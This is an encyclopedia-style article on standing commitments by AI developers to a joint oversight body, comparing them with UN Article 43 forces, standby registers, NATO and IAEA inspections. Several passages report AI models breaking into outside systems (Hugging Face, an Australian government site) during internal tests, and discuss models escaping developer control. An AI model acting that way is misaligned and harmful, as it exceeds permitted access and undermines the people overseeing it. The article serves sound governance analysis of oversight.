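# Standing commitments by AI developers to a joint oversight body

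## What a standing commitment to an oversight body is

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a standing commitment is a promise that a company or state negotiates before any emergency, specifying what it will supply, to whom and when. The recipient is a joint oversight body, an organisation that several developers or states share to oversee the safety of the most advanced AI. The company or state may promise access to AI systems and records, staff on loan, money, computing power, or obedience to the body's orders. The call-up is the moment when the body asks for these things.

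A standing commitment is meant to make safety interventions possible at short notice. A safety intervention is any step that changes what a developer does, such as an investigation or a halt in the training of a new system.

As of December 2026, no AI developer is known to have made such a promise in full. Several leading companies have promised to let outsiders evaluate their systems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a shared standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No joint body based on developers' promises can yet order a developer to act.

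### Frontier developers and their models

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The usual examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. The limits of the group are harder to define. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of a pledge by sixteen companies, includes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", a threshold that moves every few months. Lawmakers want a threshold they can measure. Anthropic's proposed framework for a US law would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A small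 company with a very capable model could fall outside that test. Any standing commitment needs a similar threshold to determine which companies have obligations to the body.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called model weights. In training, computers adjust these numbers using enormous quantities of text and other data until the model performs its tasks well. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, in practice supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, with or without the developer's consent. An order to stop a model is therefore an order to end a training run, shut down the chips or lock away the weights.

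Developers usually use a new model inside the company first, for instance to write software or help with research on its successor. This is called internal deployment. Release comes later, if at all, when the company sells access to the model or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Oversight that begins at release misses the period of internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An oversight body with the right to inspect only models headed for release would have had no right to inspect that prototype.

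### The four steps of an intervention

For a developer to change course at an outside body's request, the body has to learn of a problem, decide what to do, and issue a direction, and the developer has to carry it out. The developer has to supply something at each of these four steps, and each of those things takes longer to obtain once an emergency has begun.

**Learning of the problem.** To learn of a problem, the body needs access to models, to the records of training and testing, and to staff who will answer questions. It may have embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. It also needs a channel for reports, which Australia lacked in 2026. In June of that year, an OpenAI prototype broke into a government health-statistics website. OpenAI told the Australian government in September, by a message to a general e-mail inbox that officials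 checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The inbox can explain only a day of the three-month delay, so a duty to report by a fixed deadline would have mattered more, at least from the day OpenAI knew what had happened. The official review of the incident made 18 recommendations, including that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

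The body must now **decide** whether the facts amount to a trigger, the event or finding that permits or requires an intervention. This requires people who can read the evidence, compute to repeat a test, a trigger that the parties have agreed in advance, and someone with the right to apply it. OpenAI's safety policy has a top risk level, "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. After the Hugging Face breach, several outside experts thought the episode might have reached that level, and Nolan noted that at the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Although the trigger was written down, nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to rule on whether it had been met.

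**Issuing a direction.** A usable direction names the model, the action, the deadline and the person in the company who must see to it. It also needs authority, either from a law or from the developer's prior consent. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, evaluators registered with the US Department of Commerce would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a listed kind. Only that department could then seek a halt, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, involve more than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has done damage on that scale, though the draft's test is foreseeable risk and a near miss might satisfy it. People could dispute each of these terms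 for weeks, and if they start on the day of the emergency, the model will keep running in the meantime.

Competition law adds to the delay. Rival companies that agree to slow down may be accused of running a cartel, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, named antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown. Lawyers can clear such an agreement in advance, but they are unlikely to do it within a few days.

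**Carrying it out.** For the last step, a company must comply and must also have a tested way to stop a training run, withdraw a model from its own staff and secure the weights. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) covers part of this. The companies that signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026 committed to build mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of weights that a company has already published. Under the declaration, each company still decides for itself when to use the mechanism.

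The main harm of negotiating late is weaker compliance. Before an emergency, no company knows which of them will have to stop, so all have some reason to accept a fair rule. Once an emergency occurs, the company that would have to stop can estimate the revenue it would lose and name the rival that would overtake it, and it will bargain with those losses in mind.

### The call for tools before they are needed

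On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies endorsed this reasoning in a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the full text a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for doing so, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for carrying one out would be negligent.

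Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. But according to a count relayed by thezvi, the signatories included only just under 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 per cent of OpenAI's and about 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and nearly half of the total were from Anthropic. The signatories made no promises themselves. They asked governments to help build the means of slowing down, and a standing commitment would be one of those means.

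Critics responded immediately. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories run these companies and "could just stop". He has a point, since Anthropic postponed work on its next model four months later without anyone's permission. But that was a delay of some weeks, and the signatories had in mind a slowdown across the whole frontier, where a company that stops alone mostly loses its place to a less cautious one. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait while American companies paced themselves, and a body made up only of American companies would not solve that problem. Others suspected the large companies of wanting rules that keep smaller rivals out. Nobody has proved that motive, but the suspicion bears on who should write a joint body's standards.

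### Industry, national and international bodies

Companies can found, fund and staff an oversight body themselves. Such an industry body can start quickly and has technical expertise, but it covers only its members and has only the powers they allow it. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the planned Standards Authority's reported tasks are similarly modest. They include test standards, guidelines for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors, but not a power to give orders.

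A national body acts under the law of one country and can compel companies within its reach, whatever they have promised. In mid-2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, SecurityWeek reported, and Anthropic suspended the models for everyone for several weeks to comply. According to Nolan, the administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so although the episode proves that a government can stop a frontier developer, it is weak evidence that the decision was a good one. Australia intends to set up a dedicated regulator that can impose "significant penalties", but it has not yet published a starting date or said which companies the rules will cover.

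States create an international body by agreement, and they have hardly begun to do so for frontier AI. In Paris, the signatories went no further than recognising the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Reports differ on who signed. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. It matters more that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

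The European Union straddles these categories. Its AI Act allows the European Commission, which acts for 27 states, to demand under threat of fines that a company restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market. This power is an important exception to the general picture, but it comes from legislation, not from a promise by the companies, and it covers only one market. No international body has worldwide authority to order a frontier developer to halt a training run.

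### To whom the promise is made

A company can make a promise to itself, usually in its own safety policy. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 are an example. The company postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and it is trying out a rule that nobody may use a new frontier model for research to improve its successors until 14 days after training, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days, which a public authority could extend. When the company writes the rule for itself, it sets the length of the wait, judges its own compliance, and can drop the rule.

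A promise to the public has more witnesses, but nobody can demand that a company keep it. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to set limits for severe risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. But each company sets its own limits, with outside input, and may change its approach so long as it explains the change in public. If a company breaks its word, journalists can report it and customers can leave. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that Amodei, who welcomed the accord, argued that one company's retreat from such commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

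A standing commitment is a promise a developer makes to an oversight body, which can later invoke it. For example, a developer might agree to admit the body's evaluators within two days of a request and to suspend a training run for two weeks on its written direction. When the direction arrives, the developer must either comply or break its word. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that keeping control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A standing commitment is meant to turn willingness into a requirement, because the developer agrees while it is willing and remains bound if it later becomes unwilling. The developer still controls the training run, however, and the body may have no way to stop it directly.

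The best-known promise of this type is in Article 43 of the 1945 United Nations Charter, where member states undertook to make armed forces available to the Security Council "on its call", on terms they would negotiate later.

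## Forces promised in advance to the United Nations

The founders of the United Nations wanted to correct a weakness of its predecessor between the world wars, the League of Nations. The League could recommend military sanctions but had no forces, and each member decided for itself whether to take part. The founders therefore decided that each nation should agree in advance to provide forces at the call of the Security Council, the UN organ responsible for international peace. Herschel Johnson, an American delegate, gave this account in June 1947, when the Council debated how to put Article 43 of the UN Charter into effect, according to the record of its *Hundred and thirty-eighth meeting* (1947). Johnson ruled out a permanent UN army of the kind that nations have, because the UN is not a world government and its members are sovereign. Under Article 43, soldiers would stay in their national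 armies until the Council needed them.

### The plan in Articles 43 to 47

Article 43 leaves the details to "special agreements" that the Council would negotiate with single members or groups of members. Each agreement had to specify the numbers and types of forces, their readiness, their general location, and the facilities and other help the member would provide, including passage through its territory. The member then had to ratify the agreement under its own constitution. A country that joined the UN therefore accepted a duty to promise forces, but it didn't have to supply any particular forces until it had signed and ratified an agreement.

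The next four articles deal with the use of the forces (Levin 2024, *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*). Article 44 gives contributors a limited say in return for their troops. Most contributors would have had no seat on the Council, which then had eleven members, five of them permanent (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). When the Council has decided to use force and wants troops from a country without a seat, it must first invite that country to join the decisions about the use of its own contingent. Levin reads this as a right to vote, but the country has no say in the earlier decision to use force at all.

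Article 45 requires members to hold national air-force contingents "immediately available" for joint action, so that the United Nations can respond quickly. Australia objected in 1945 that the text mentioned only aircraft. The British delegate replied that the wording merely stressed how quickly air power could act, and the Americans added that the special agreements could provide for other rapid-response forces. Australia withdrew its objection on condition that the drafting committee include both interpretations in its report.

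Articles 46 and 47 create the Military Staff Committee, which consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. Its tasks are to advise the Council on military questions, help it plan operations, and give strategic direction to the forces at its disposal. The Charter deferred the question of who would command those forces. Under Article 106, the five permanent members were to consult one another on joint action until the special agreements came into force.

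### What the committee agreed in 1947

The committee first met in London on 3 February 1946, according to the United Nations yearbook chapter *The Security Council*. Later that month, the Council told it to study Article 43 from a military point of view. According to Johnson, the committee made little progress until the General Assembly, in which all members sit, urged faster progress at the end of the year. The Council then set a deadline of 30 April 1947, and the committee met it with a report of 41 draft articles, which the UN published as *Security Council official records, 2nd year. Special supplement no. 1* (1947).

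The five delegations agreed on 25 of the 41 articles. The United Nations' *Article 43*, the organisation's own account, reprints them all and notes which delegations accepted each one. The forces were to come from the best trained and equipped units that members already maintained. Nobody would press a country to enlarge its army to contribute. The five permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and a smaller country that could not send troops could offer facilities or other assistance instead.

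The delegations also agreed that each contributor would keep its units ready for combat, or able to become ready within a time limit set in its special agreement. It would provide replacements, equipment, supplies and transport for its own troops at all times, and hold reserves at a level set by the agreement. To change the size of its contribution later, it would have to negotiate an additional agreement with the Council.

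Until the call-up, each country would have exclusive command of its troops. After it, the Council would control them, with strategic direction from the Military Staff Committee. But each country would still appoint the officers who led its contingent, and its own discipline and regulations would still apply. These officers could communicate directly with their government on all matters, so an officer who doubted an order could consult his government before obeying it.

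### What the committee left open

The largest dispute was over how much each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted the five to contribute equally, in overall strength and in the mix of land, sea and air forces, unless the Council made an exception. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, which could differ widely from one service to another. The United States could then have sent mainly ships and bombers while China sent mainly infantry. Under the Soviet rule, the country with the fewest usable ships would normally have limited the naval contribution of all five. The Soviet delegation argued that unequal contributions would give some states an advantage. According to Levin, the Americans replied that a rule of equality would make it harder to obtain forces from smaller countries, which could never match the permanent members.

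The delegations also disagreed about where the troops should wait. The Soviet Union wanted each country to keep its contingent within its own borders, except for troops in former enemy territory. Britain, China and the United States wanted to let contributors station them anywhere they had a legal right to be. France proposed a list of permitted kinds of place. Johnson told the Council that contingents spread around the world would help it act quickly, and that his country could not have reached its enemies in the last war without bases near them. The Soviet Union had few bases overseas and worried that such deployments would help its rivals encircle it.

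Britain, China and the United States wanted every special agreement to include a general guarantee that UN forces could use a member's available bases. The Soviet draft promised assistance and rights of passage but did not mention bases.

The dispute over when troops should withdraw looked smaller, but it mattered a great deal because each permanent member had a veto. Four delegations proposed that troops leave as soon as possible after completing their task, at a time for the Council to fix. The Soviet Union proposed that they return to their own territory within 30 to 90 days unless the Council decided otherwise. A single permanent member could have stopped the Council from setting a withdrawal date under the first proposal, or blocked an extension and sent the troops home under the second.

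China and France wanted a contributor to be able to take back its promised troops for its own use in self-defence or a national emergency, and to resume its obligations as soon as possible afterwards. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States rejected this. Such a right would have been hard to reconcile with the purpose of the force, because a war that led the Security Council to call on the troops could also be an emergency for the countries supplying them.

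The Council discussed the report in June and July 1947. It provisionally adopted the articles on which the committee had agreed, but could not agree on the first disputed article it examined, which dealt with whether contributions should be equal or comparable. It stopped on 15 July and did not take up the other disputed articles.

### How large the force was to be

On 25 June, during this debate, the Council had asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the force. Three delegations gave figures five days later, and a newspaper report headed *Estimates of Police Force for U.N.O* published them at the time. The figures are for the whole UN force, combining contributions from all countries.

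| Estimate by | Army divisions | Aircraft | Battleships | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 3 | 6 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 8 to 12 | 1,200 | 2 | 4 |

China submitted no figures but agreed with the British. The Harvard Crimson, which reported the same estimates, put a full-strength American division at roughly 14,000 men, so the American proposal came to about 280,000 ground troops. It also called for 1,250 bombers and 2,250 fighters, compared with 600 bombers and 400 fighters in the British proposal. The Soviet Union declined to give numbers until the Council had agreed on the principles.

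According to *Letter dated 2 July 1948* (Vasiliev, 1948), all five delegations had submitted estimates by 31 July 1947. A subcommittee spent the rest of the year trying to reconcile them, and the full committee spent the first half of 1948 on the subcommittee's findings. Vasiliev, the Soviet general who chaired the committee, told the Council in the letter that his colleagues could make no further progress until the Council settled the disputed principles. By then the Council had not discussed those principles for almost a year. No country has ever signed an Article 43 agreement.

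The American army planned on a much smaller scale than the United States had proposed. Its representative on the committee, Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, recommended contributing two divisions with their supporting services, or 50,000 to 60,000 men. He gave his reasons in a secret memorandum to the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway 1947). Two divisions from each of the five permanent members would have supplied half of the twenty that the American delegation wanted. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the United States could have made up for a small army contingent with ships and aircraft. Even so, a government that wants a large common force may want its own share to be small, and AI developers who negotiate over a joint body's resources will have the same reason to limit their own contributions.

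### Why no agreement followed

The usual explanation is the Cold War. The committee's report supports this well, since the Soviet Union stood alone against the other four delegations on 11 of the 16 articles still in dispute. Soviet concerns about unequal contributions and foreign bases were those of a country that expected its partners to become its enemies. The Americans had similar fears. Ridgway wrote that a single American division would probably serve under an intermediate commander of another nationality. If that commander were Russian, Ridgway expected a "brutal disregard for the value of American lives", which might lead the American public to force a withdrawal and so bring down the operation. He preferred a corps of two divisions partly because its American commander would answer directly to Washington, subject only to the operational control of the allied commander-in-chief.

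Levin also cites a different explanation from the historian Jonathan Soffer, that governments did not want to give anyone else control of their armed forces. Ridgway's memorandum supports this as well. He warned that once the Council had called up the American troops, it could send them anywhere in the world, and the United States could not use them elsewhere even if its national interests required it. The army would have to "write it off", he wrote of the contingent. That objection would have applied even if every other member had been friendly. The French and Chinese wish for a right of recall also supports Soffer's explanation, since neither country sided with the Soviet Union in the argument.

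In the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, at least six states, most prominently Russia, spoke in favour of implementing Article 43, and UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali listed the agreements as an option. The United States and Britain did not publicly support the idea, and no agreements followed. During the Persian Gulf War of 1991, the United States had already opposed putting allied forces under the Military Staff Committee. This is only partial evidence, but it suggests that although rivalry was enough to stop the negotiations in 1947, ending it was not enough to revive them.

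The test is imperfect, however, because the great powers needed Article 43 less by then. Since Korea in 1950, the Council had been able to authorise coalitions of willing countries without special agreements. A country that could lead such a coalition had little reason to promise troops for operations it might not lead.

The Council also made a procedural mistake. The Charter allowed it to conclude an agreement with a single willing country, and a few early agreements would have shown what such a promise looked like in practice. Instead, it asked for general principles that would apply to every country, so a quarrel among five governments held up agreements with some fifty others. Levin argues that the Council could still begin negotiations by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. He also provisionally concludes that Articles 43 to 47 remain in force.

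The Military Staff Committee still meets, and did so 33 times in 2023. It mostly reviews peacekeeping missions and advises informally, and it has never helped the Council command any forces.

### Standby arrangements and Rwanda

The UN asks governments to volunteer troops rather than calling on forces promised in advance. Its best-known operations are peacekeeping missions, which generally have the consent of the parties to a conflict and try to hold a ceasefire or support a settlement. The first armed mission went to Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956. The UN negotiates with governments over troops from scratch for each new mission, which takes time. From 1993, the UN Secretariat tried to shorten this process with a register, the United Nations Standby Arrangements System.

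A government that joined the system told the UN which units it might provide, what equipment they had, and how quickly they could deploy. Some governments confirmed these details in a memorandum of understanding. When a mission needed troops, UN planners could look for suitable units and approach their governments immediately. Each government still decided for each mission whether to send troops.

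The system's hardest test came almost immediately, in April 1994, when extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias began killing members of the Tutsi minority, as well as Hutu opponents of the government. The UN had a peacekeeping force of about 2,500 in the country. Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day, Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, and on 21 April the Security Council cut the force to about 270. On 17 May, while the massacres continued, the Council reversed itself and authorised 5,500 troops.

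When the UN decided to enlarge its force in Rwanda in 1994, 19 governments had promised to keep troops on standby for the UN. None agreed to contribute to the enlarged force, Boutros-Ghali reported in January 1995. By late July 1994 the mission had only about 550 soldiers, a tenth of its authorised strength, and the genocide was over. It had killed an estimated 800,000 people in about 100 days.

In May 1994 the UN had a list of units with names, numbers and response times, but no government had given up the right to refuse, and all of them refused. A lack of equipment caused further delay. Ghana was willing to send troops but had no armoured vehicles for them, and the UN spent weeks negotiating the loan of about fifty from the United States.

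Binding agreements would not have saved everyone. The Council did not ask for more troops until nearly six weeks after the killing began, and in April it had reduced the existing force. Article 43 would have given it soldiers to call on, but it would still have had to decide to use them. A firm promise could have made a difference after 17 May, when the Council had asked for more troops but they did not come.

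The episode shows the difference between two kinds of contribution. A **listed contribution** is entered in a register, but its owner decides whether to supply it only when asked. A **callable contribution** is one its owner has agreed to supply on request, under conditions both sides settled beforehand. If a frontier developer tells a joint oversight body that it has twenty engineers and a block of compute suitable for emergencies, but may refuse to provide them, it has made a listed contribution. These resources may look impressive in an annual report, but the body may still receive nothing when it asks for them.

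### A standby brigade and the present register

Several countries drew practical lessons from Rwanda. In December 1996, Austria, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden signed a letter of intent to form the Multinational Standby High Readiness Brigade for United Nations Operations, or SHIRBRIG. They planned a force of 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers that could deploy within 15 to 30 days, and more countries joined later. The brigade had a small permanent planning staff near Copenhagen, and its members trained to common standards. This was an improvement because a UN mission usually brings together units that have never met.

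Each member government kept the right to decide case by case whether its units would take part, and the 15-to-30-day period began only after that decision. The planners tried to compensate by gathering a pool of units larger than the brigade, so that if one country declined to send its engineers, another might send some. This works when governments refuse for unrelated reasons, but it gives little protection when many refuse for the same reason, as they did over Rwanda.

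SHIRBRIG made its main deployment in late 2000, to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea, after the two countries had agreed to stop fighting. It supplied the mission's headquarters, and Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands sent troops. It later helped the UN set up headquarters in Liberia and Sudan, but its members did not deploy a brigade again. By then, Afghanistan and other operations were taking up many of their available soldiers, and they closed SHIRBRIG in 2009.

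The planning staff was more useful than the promised troops. It belonged to the brigade permanently and could start work at once, whereas each combat unit could deploy only after its government made a new decision. An AI oversight body could likewise rely more on a few staff of its own than on many people it has to request.

In 2015 the UN replaced its standby system with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System. A government first registers a unit. UN officials may then visit to inspect its people and equipment, so they can find any shortage of vehicles or training before a mission needs the unit. The two sides can also work out the terms of deployment in advance. At the highest level, rapid deployment, the government pledges that the unit can go within 60 days of a UN request.

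The UN's goal, recommended in 2000 by a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, was to be able to deploy a traditional peacekeeping mission within 30 days of the Council's decision and a complex one within 90. A unit that leaves 60 days after a request cannot meet the 30-day target. The register has better information than its predecessor but the same weakness, because the government still makes the final decision.

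### NATO's two kinds of commitment

NATO, the military alliance of North American and European countries, combines a general promise to help with more precise arrangements for particular forces. The general promise is in Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, which says that an armed attack on one member is an attack on all. Each ally must then assist the victim, but it chooses how, by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force.

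NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the 11 September 2001 attacks on the United States. The allies sent surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies and ships to watch the eastern Mediterranean. This was useful, but the United States fought the first months of the war in Afghanistan largely outside NATO's command. Article 5's promise to help "as necessary" produced help, but of a kind nobody could have planned around.

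For that reason the allies also commit particular units. NATO's commander in Europe, always an American officer, commands some forces in peacetime, most visibly the fighter aircraft that stand ready to intercept intruders. Governments agree to place "assigned" forces under NATO command at a specified stage of alert or in other circumstances set out in advance, and to hand over "earmarked" forces at some future time. During the Cold War, West Germany assigned almost all of its combat forces to NATO, and commanders could draw up detailed plans for them.

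Troops assigned to NATO still belong to their national government, which pays and disciplines them and usually makes the final decision to transfer them to NATO command. The government can also reverse the assignment, as France did in 1966 when it withdrew its forces from the alliance's integrated command. France remained a party to the treaty and was still bound by Article 5.

Such arrangements can be exact. NATO's current force model, agreed in 2022, sets targets of more than 100,000 troops available within 10 days, about 200,000 more within 10 to 30 days, and at least another 500,000 within 30 to 180 days. These are planning figures, and no attack on a NATO member has yet tested them in full. They are still more useful to a commander than Article 5 alone, because each group of troops has a deadline.

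NATO members expect to use their forces against an outsider who threatens them all, so keeping their promise usually serves their own security. That may not be true of commitments made under Article 43 or to an AI oversight body. Ridgway's two divisions might have gone to a conflict in which the United States had no interest, and an AI developer might have to send engineers to help stop one of its own models.

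### The design choices

These arrangements differ on four points that any standing commitment has to settle.

| Arrangement | What members offer | Who pays | Who commands after a call-up | Does each call-up need fresh consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43, as the committee planned it | Units, facilities and passage | The contributor | The Security Council, through national officers | No, once an agreement is in force |
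| UN standby registers | Units with stated response times | The UN reimburses the contributor | A UN force commander | Yes |
| SHIRBRIG | A pool of units and a permanent staff | Members pay for preparation, the UN for missions | A UN force commander | Yes |
| NATO assigned forces | Units at a set level of readiness | Mostly the contributor | A NATO commander, within national limits | Usually |

A register of promised troops is of little use unless it also lists their vehicles. The 1947 plan rightly asked contributors for complete units with supplies, transport and reserves, and the present UN register adds inspection. A joint oversight body should likewise ask for commitments that work together. Five outside specialists in AI security can do little on the first day of an emergency if they have no accounts on the developer's systems and no compute to run their tests. Occasional unannounced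 exercises would reveal such gaps before an incident.

If contributors pay for their own forces, the common body needs less money, but rich members can offer more and every member has a reason to offer little. The five delegations in 1947 could not agree on what should happen when a country was unable to supply its own troops. UN peacekeeping solves part of this problem by reimbursing governments at standard rates, which lets poorer countries take part. It also separates the countries that send soldiers from those that decide on missions. Levin notes that in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors of peacekeeping troops and police had a seat on the Security Council. Article 44 gives such countries a say in the use of their own troops, but only for forces provided under Article 43 agreements.

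The 1947 committee gave the Council control of the force but left each contingent under its own officers, who could contact their governments at any time. Governments are unlikely to accept less for their soldiers. A developer that lends staff to an oversight body may want the same arrangement, but it would do more harm there. Even if an engineer on loan takes instructions from the body, sending every finding to an employer under investigation would let the employer prepare its answer. The terms of the loan must therefore specify whose instructions prevail, what the engineer may report home, and whether the employer can recall the engineer before the work is finished.

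Requiring fresh consent for each call-up did the most damage in Rwanda, and the UN's founders had provided for this problem. The United States prepared for Article 43 by passing the United Nations Participation Act in 1945. Under the Act, Congress would have to approve each special agreement, which would cover a limited number of troops, but the president could then supply those troops without asking Congress again.

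A developer's board could similarly approve an agreement with an oversight body that names the staff, equipment and access on offer, sets a maximum for each, and requires the company's managers to supply them when the body makes a valid request. The maximum would protect the company from open-ended demands. The company could still break the agreement later, as any government could have broken an Article 43 agreement, but it would have to do so openly. The governments that stayed away from Rwanda had not promised to go, so they broke no agreement.

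## Access to models, records and staff

A standing commitment on access has to list what the joint oversight body may see, how soon, and for how long. Otherwise, a developer can truthfully say that it has let outsiders in while showing them very little.

### What access can cover

| Access to | What the body can learn | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| A model before release | What the model can do, while the developer can still hold it back | Product plans |
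| A version without safeguards | How much harm the model could help someone do if its refusals failed | A dangerous tool, if anyone steals or leaks it |
| Training records | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and when a problem first appeared | The methods that rivals would most like to copy |
| Internal deployments | What the company's own staff use a model for, and with what permissions | Research plans, code and sometimes customers' data |
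| Incident logs | What a model did, and whether the company's account of it is complete | Legal liability, and private data about victims |
| Employees | Doubts and failures that nobody wrote down | Personal privacy and confidential legal advice |

Access to an unreleased model is of little use if it lasts only a few days. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release in 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its tests and received only four business days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

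A model version without safeguards is the most dangerous item in the table and, for some purposes, the most informative. The public version may refuse to help with a weapon, so an evaluator who tests only that version learns how well the refusals work, but not how much help the model could give someone who bypassed them or stole the weights.

It is hard for investigators to know whether incident logs are complete. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, investigate at its offices. They planned to stay two days but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. If they had kept to the original plan, they would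 have written their report from partial records. A standing commitment should let investigators see a list of all the logs that exist and stay until they have the ones they need.

Anyone who receives such access also becomes a target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. A joint oversight body would attract more attacks because it would hold the secrets of several rival developers. Its inspectors could reduce the risk by working on each developer's premises and computers, but the developer could then watch what they looked at.

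A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that developers and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large consultancy can comply by using separate teams. A joint oversight body that had to keep its teams apart in the same way would have trouble noticing that two developers had the same problem.

### How nuclear inspectors get in

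The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the longest experience of access negotiated in advance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires every member country without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. The country declares all its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it, which inspectors check by counting, weighing and sampling the material. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. The agreement sets how often inspectors may come, which points in a plant they may visit, and how much notice they must give, usually between a day and a week.

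The IAEA's standard agreement, drafted in the early 1970s, addresses several concerns that AI developers now raise. The agency must protect commercial secrets. A country may require inspectors to study its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so that no copies leave. It may also reject individual inspectors, but if it does so repeatedly, the agency's Board of Governors, a committee of member states, can take up the matter.

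For twenty years IAEA inspectors mostly visited places where countries had declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings on a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, and its Board approved the model text in 1997. A country that accepts the Protocol must declare much more, including other buildings on its nuclear sites and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. The country may cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect its secrets, but it must still give them a way to check what they came to check. More than 140 countries have brought the Protocol into force.

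Internal deployment is the closest parallel in AI to Iraq's undeclared nuclear buildings, and a standing commitment would need an equivalent of the IAEA's Additional Protocol to cover it.

North Korea refused an IAEA inspection in 1993. The year before, it had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times and might be hiding more. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. The agency may request such a visit, outside its routine inspections, when its information is inadequate. North Korea replied that the sites were military and would not let the inspectors in. The Board gave it a month to comply. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the Board reported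 it to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no penalty.

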